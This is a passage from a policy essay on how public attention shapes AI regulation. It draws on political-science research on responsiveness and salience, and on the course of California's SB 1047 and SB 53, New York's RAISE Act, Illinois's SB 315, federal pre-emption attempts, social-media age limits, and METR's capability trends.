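Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters want AI rules with a strictness of 60 out of 100, but the current rules are at 40. The signal is the difference, +20, so voters ask for stricter rules. If legislators raise the strictness to 55, the signal falls to +5. If they raise it to 70, the signal becomes −10 and voters ask for looser rules.

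Soroka and Wlezien tested this with polls and budgets from the United States, Britain and Canada, covering 19 policy areas in all. Politicians responded to shifts in what the public wanted, and the public adjusted its demands as policy changed. For example, Americans tend to want less military, health or welfare spending after it rises, according to the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*. Both responses were stronger in some areas than in others, partly because of differences in salience and in how governments divide power.

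Distraction could break this system if people stop demanding anything, or if they keep making the same demand because they haven't noticed what the government did. Soroka (2017) says the thermostat works only if citizens get enough clear and accurate information about policy, and that a federal system can affect how clear that information is. American AI policy is especially hard to follow, since states pass laws that the federal government tries to block. In February 2026, after California and New York had both enacted laws on frontier AI, Americans had less confidence in government regulation of AI than in 2024. They may have wanted much stricter laws, or they may never have heard of the new ones.

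The evidence comes from spending, which researchers can measure in dollars. AI regulation has no such scale, so the public may find it harder to judge whether it is increasing or decreasing.

### Whose opinions predict policy

If politicians ignore ordinary citizens anyway, it hardly matters whether feeds and chatbots distract them. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page came close to this conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then estimated how well three groups' preferences predicted the outcome. A higher number means a stronger relationship:

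| Group | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (middle of the income range) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

After accounting for the other two groups, Gilens and Page found that average citizens had almost no influence. Journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page did not use that word for their finding.

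Bashir (2015) objected that average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so Gilens and Page's method can't reliably show whose wishes politicians followed. The two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir simulated data with the same properties and gave average citizens a true influence of about 0.4. In more than a fifth of the simulations, the method still estimated their influence as essentially zero. In the 185 cases where the two groups disagreed, average citizens got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time.

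In *Simulating representation*, Gilens defended the original estimates. He recalculated their margins of error from 2,000 random draws of the data and got nearly the same results.

Gilens had also used another method, which kept only the policies on which income groups differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can hide the influence of poorer people even when they have some. These invented figures show how. Each cell gives the share of proposals that became law:

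| Support among poorer people | Proposals the rich liked more | Proposals the rich liked less | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | – | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | – | 30% | 30% |

Within each of the two kinds of proposal, those with more support from poorer people are more likely to become law. Combining the two kinds in equal numbers makes this relationship disappear, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

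Enns thinks the data are better suited to studying the public as a whole. In that analysis, public opinion predicted policy at least as well as business groups' positions did (estimates of 3.11 and 2.37), though the difference could be due to chance. Enns had earlier argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. Judging by the title, he did not think such a coincidence was enough.

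Bashir and Enns make the stronger case, but it doesn't show that the public has as much power as AI companies. The "affluent" in these studies are people with a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, such as a married couple who both teach in public schools. As Enns points out, the data can't measure the influence of billionaires. The data also can't show that public opinion caused the policies, since politicians sometimes persuade the public first.

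These studies measured what people wanted but not how much they thought about it. If politicians simply followed the polls, a distracted public would still get the policies it wanted, because people can answer a pollster without having given the issue much thought.

### When few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that public attention makes a large difference to policy. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He studied the rules on buying and selling companies in Europe and Japan, an issue few voters follow. On such issues, managers' organizations know the details and keep working on the rules, and politicians lose nothing by giving these organizations what they want. A later article, *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, found that this kind of low-profile lobbying had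 survived the rise of populism.

If Culpepper is right, most people can support AI regulation and still get little of it. Distraction would then help AI companies even if it changed nobody's opinion.

Scandals can quickly make an issue matter more to the public. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) reports a March 2023 experiment with 3,986 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Some read an article about the 2018 scandal in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica got private data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Others read about an ordinary retailer. The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points on a five-point scale in the United States and by 0.10 in Britain. It also made the issue more important to readers. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, strong support for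 regulation rose from 36% to 50%.

The experiment shows that an old scandal can still make people care about a technical subject, and that people on the right react about as much as people on the left. But it measured attitudes after a single article, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. People who came to see the issue as more important also said they were more willing to protest or contact a politician, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

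Public interest in a problem usually fades. In a 1972 article on environmental policy, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle with five stages. At first, few people notice a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution. People later realize what a solution would cost, gradually lose interest, and move on to something else. Downs wrote long before social media, so if the public lost interest in AI risk after a few months, that would not be evidence that feeds had weakened its attention.

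A short burst of attention can still have lasting effects. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas whose peaks came in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. New agencies had staff, budgets and clients, and they remained after the public lost interest.

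Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that changing an agency is not the same as solving a problem. But their results suggest that a society needs to worry about AI only at the right moment, provided it uses that moment to create an institution that will keep working afterwards.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first major attempt in the United States to regulate the most dangerous uses and failures of frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, with support from the Center for AI Safety's political arm and other advocacy groups. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

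The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent researcher, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

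Culpepper's theory fits this case well. Polls by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favor, but AI was hardly an election issue in 2024, and few voters would have punished Newsom for a veto. Support also depended on how the bill was described. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, used a different description in its own poll and found only 28% in favor. When most people haven't heard of a bill, lobbyists on each side can word a poll so that most respondents agree with them.

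Lobbying may not have decided the outcome, though. Academics also criticized the bill, and Newsom's stated objection was reasonable.

### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a study of frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener then rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to follow many of the recommendations. It left out SB 1047's requirement to be able to shut a model down, its outside audits, and its provision on lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

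State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final version was much closer to California's law, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

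Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Details of the other two laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Bill | Outcome | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plans, ability to shut models down, yearly audits, lawsuits by the attorney general |
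| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Individual legislators mattered most at the start, since the bills might not have existed without Wiener or Bores. Experts strongly influenced the contents of SB 53, and both governors had the power to force changes. Companies could not prevent these laws, but the provisions they disliked most tended to disappear. The companies also disagreed with one another, which made it easier for legislators to act.

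Voters influenced these bills less directly. No mass movement backed any of them, and few people have an opinion on whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days. But legislators could see from polls that most people wanted safeguards, so voting for a bill carried little risk. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for views that people hold but don't act on unless something provokes them. Politicians may respond to latent opinion because they fear what will happen if people start paying attention.

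This suggests that distraction could also do harm by changing how politicians expect the public to react. A public that rarely thinks about AI can still influence policy, as long as politicians believe an accident or a scandal could rouse it. If they came to believe that nothing would, they could safely ignore the polls.

The sequence of laws is also consistent with low attention producing weak laws rather than none. California and New York enacted their laws while AI was a minor issue for voters, and both dropped their strongest provisions. The yearly audit returned in Illinois in 2026, when people cared more about AI. But Illinois legislators could also build on two existing laws, and AI models had become far more capable. Four bills in three states are too few to separate these explanations.

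### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. A measure like this can pass with little public attention when it is part of a huge budget bill, because few voters read such bills and legislators are under pressure to pass them.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium, along with child-safety groups and musicians who feared AI imitations. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

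The moratorium's defeat depended more on the attention of organized groups than on that of the general public. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and would have noticed the moratorium even if voters had been distracted. Their allies also raised widely understood concerns, such as children's safety, which were probably more persuasive than catastrophic risk would have been.

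Attempts to block state AI laws continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court, though an order can't repeal a state law. The following June, his administration was offering child-safety legislation in exchange for a law that would override the states. Supporters of state laws have to defeat every such attempt, because their opponents need only one to succeed. That is harder if the public loses interest between attempts, unless governors and advocacy groups keep watch for it.

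### How long social media took

Social media shows how slow the response to a new technology can be. About half of American adults used a social network by 2011, and Facebook reached a billion users worldwide in 2012. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, the first national law of its kind, took effect on December 10, 2025. If we count from 2011, the delay was 14 years.

Public distraction is an obvious suspect, since the people who would have had to demand limits were the ones scrolling. But for most of that time there was little strong evidence of harm:

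| Event | Year | Years after half of US adults had joined |
|---|---|---|
| Large randomized trial of leaving Facebook published | 2020 | 9 |
| Study of Facebook's arrival at US colleges published | 2022 | 11 |
| Australia passes its law | 2024 | 13 |
| Australia's law takes effect | 2025 | 14 |

The trial was Allcott and Gentzkow's 2018 experiment, in which people also became slightly happier without Facebook. The college study was *Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook opened to some colleges earlier than others between 2004 and 2006, which gave the researchers a natural experiment. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers published this result more than a decade after the surveys they used, so an attentive public could have had the answer much sooner only if researchers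 had looked for it sooner. Both studies concern adults, and the evidence about younger teenagers, whom Australia's law covers, is still disputed.

Social media companies also slowed regulation. They controlled the best data on their users, and Facebook's internal research into how Instagram affected teenagers became public in 2021 because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it. In the United States, industry groups persuaded courts to block several state laws on free-speech grounds. A more attentive public could have pressed companies to release their data, but it could not have reversed the court rulings.

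The length of the delay depends on what counts as a response. The European Union passed a broad law on online platforms in 2022 and Britain passed one in 2023, though neither set a national minimum age as Australia did. Other countries have followed Australia's example, including France, whose National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026, and Indonesia, which began restricting accounts for children under 16 that March.

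Australian politicians moved fast once the public was paying attention. Parents and newspapers campaigned for a minimum age for social media in 2024, and Parliament passed the law about a week after the government introduced it. Most of the 14 years had gone by before the issue became prominent.

### A faster technology

AI may not allow that much time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for *m* months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of:

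2^(m / 3.6)

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| From the passing of Australia's law to its taking effect | About 12 months | About 10 times |
| From the signing of SB 315 to the start of its audits | About 18 months | About 32 times |
| From the publication of the college study to Australia's law taking effect | About 37 months | About 1,200 times |

Over 14 years, the formula gives a factor of more than 100 trillion. This kind of trend is unlikely to last that long, so the calculation is useful only for short delays. But even short delays are already a problem. In spring 2025, when California was considering SB 53, a model could do software tasks about an hour long. By November 2026, public models could do tasks up to 27 hours long, measured on a newer, harder set of tasks.

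A model's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon. Some laws also keep up with AI progress better than others. A rule that names a particular test can be out of date in a year, but a duty to report serious incidents applies to whatever models a company builds. Laws on frontier AI have relied mostly on duties of this kind.

Legislators have been much quicker with AI than they were with social media. SB 53 took effect just over three years after the release of ChatGPT, before any catastrophe had shown that it was needed. Legislators could act this early because experts had warned them and they didn't wait for the kind of evidence that took social media researchers a decade to gather. So legislators can respond quickly even when the public is not very engaged. It is less clear whether they would pass something much stricter based on warnings alone.

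Public attention could determine whether a bill that is close to passing succeeds, as news coverage did for relief to borderline disasters. If an AI accident created an opening for legislation that lasted a few months, the length of the tasks AI models can complete might double once or twice in that time.

### Public pressure and poorly aimed rules

Public attention can make politicians act without determining what they do. In 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpacking plants. He wanted readers to care about the workers, but they were more upset about what was in their meat. Within months, Congress passed food safety laws, which were good but addressed the danger that readers could imagine happening to themselves. Conditions for the workers did not get the same attention.

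AI could produce a similar mismatch. A town that bans a data center may save water and keep its electricity bills down, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. Australia's law has a related weakness. It keeps children under 16 from having accounts but doesn't require companies to change how they rank posts, so a feed can be just as engaging once a user turns 16. More than 140 Australian and international experts had warned in an open letter that an age limit was too blunt. Parliament debated the law for only about a week, which left little time to consider alternatives.

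Culpepper and colleagues explain why scandals might lead to such rules. A scandal gets people's attention by turning a complicated problem into a simple story with a villain. This works well when the villain caused the problem, but less well for loss of control over AI, which could result from competition between companies that each took reasonable precautions.

Laws made out of public view can also be poorly aimed. For example, a law that only requires companies to publish a safety framework does little if the framework is bad.

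In an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper said public outrage creates an opening for people who have spent years promoting a particular reform. The policy that follows a burst of public attention therefore depends partly on which proposals are ready. If a serious AI accident happened soon, legislators could copy the audits from Illinois, the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, or a ban on data centers, which has already won many more elections than the other two.
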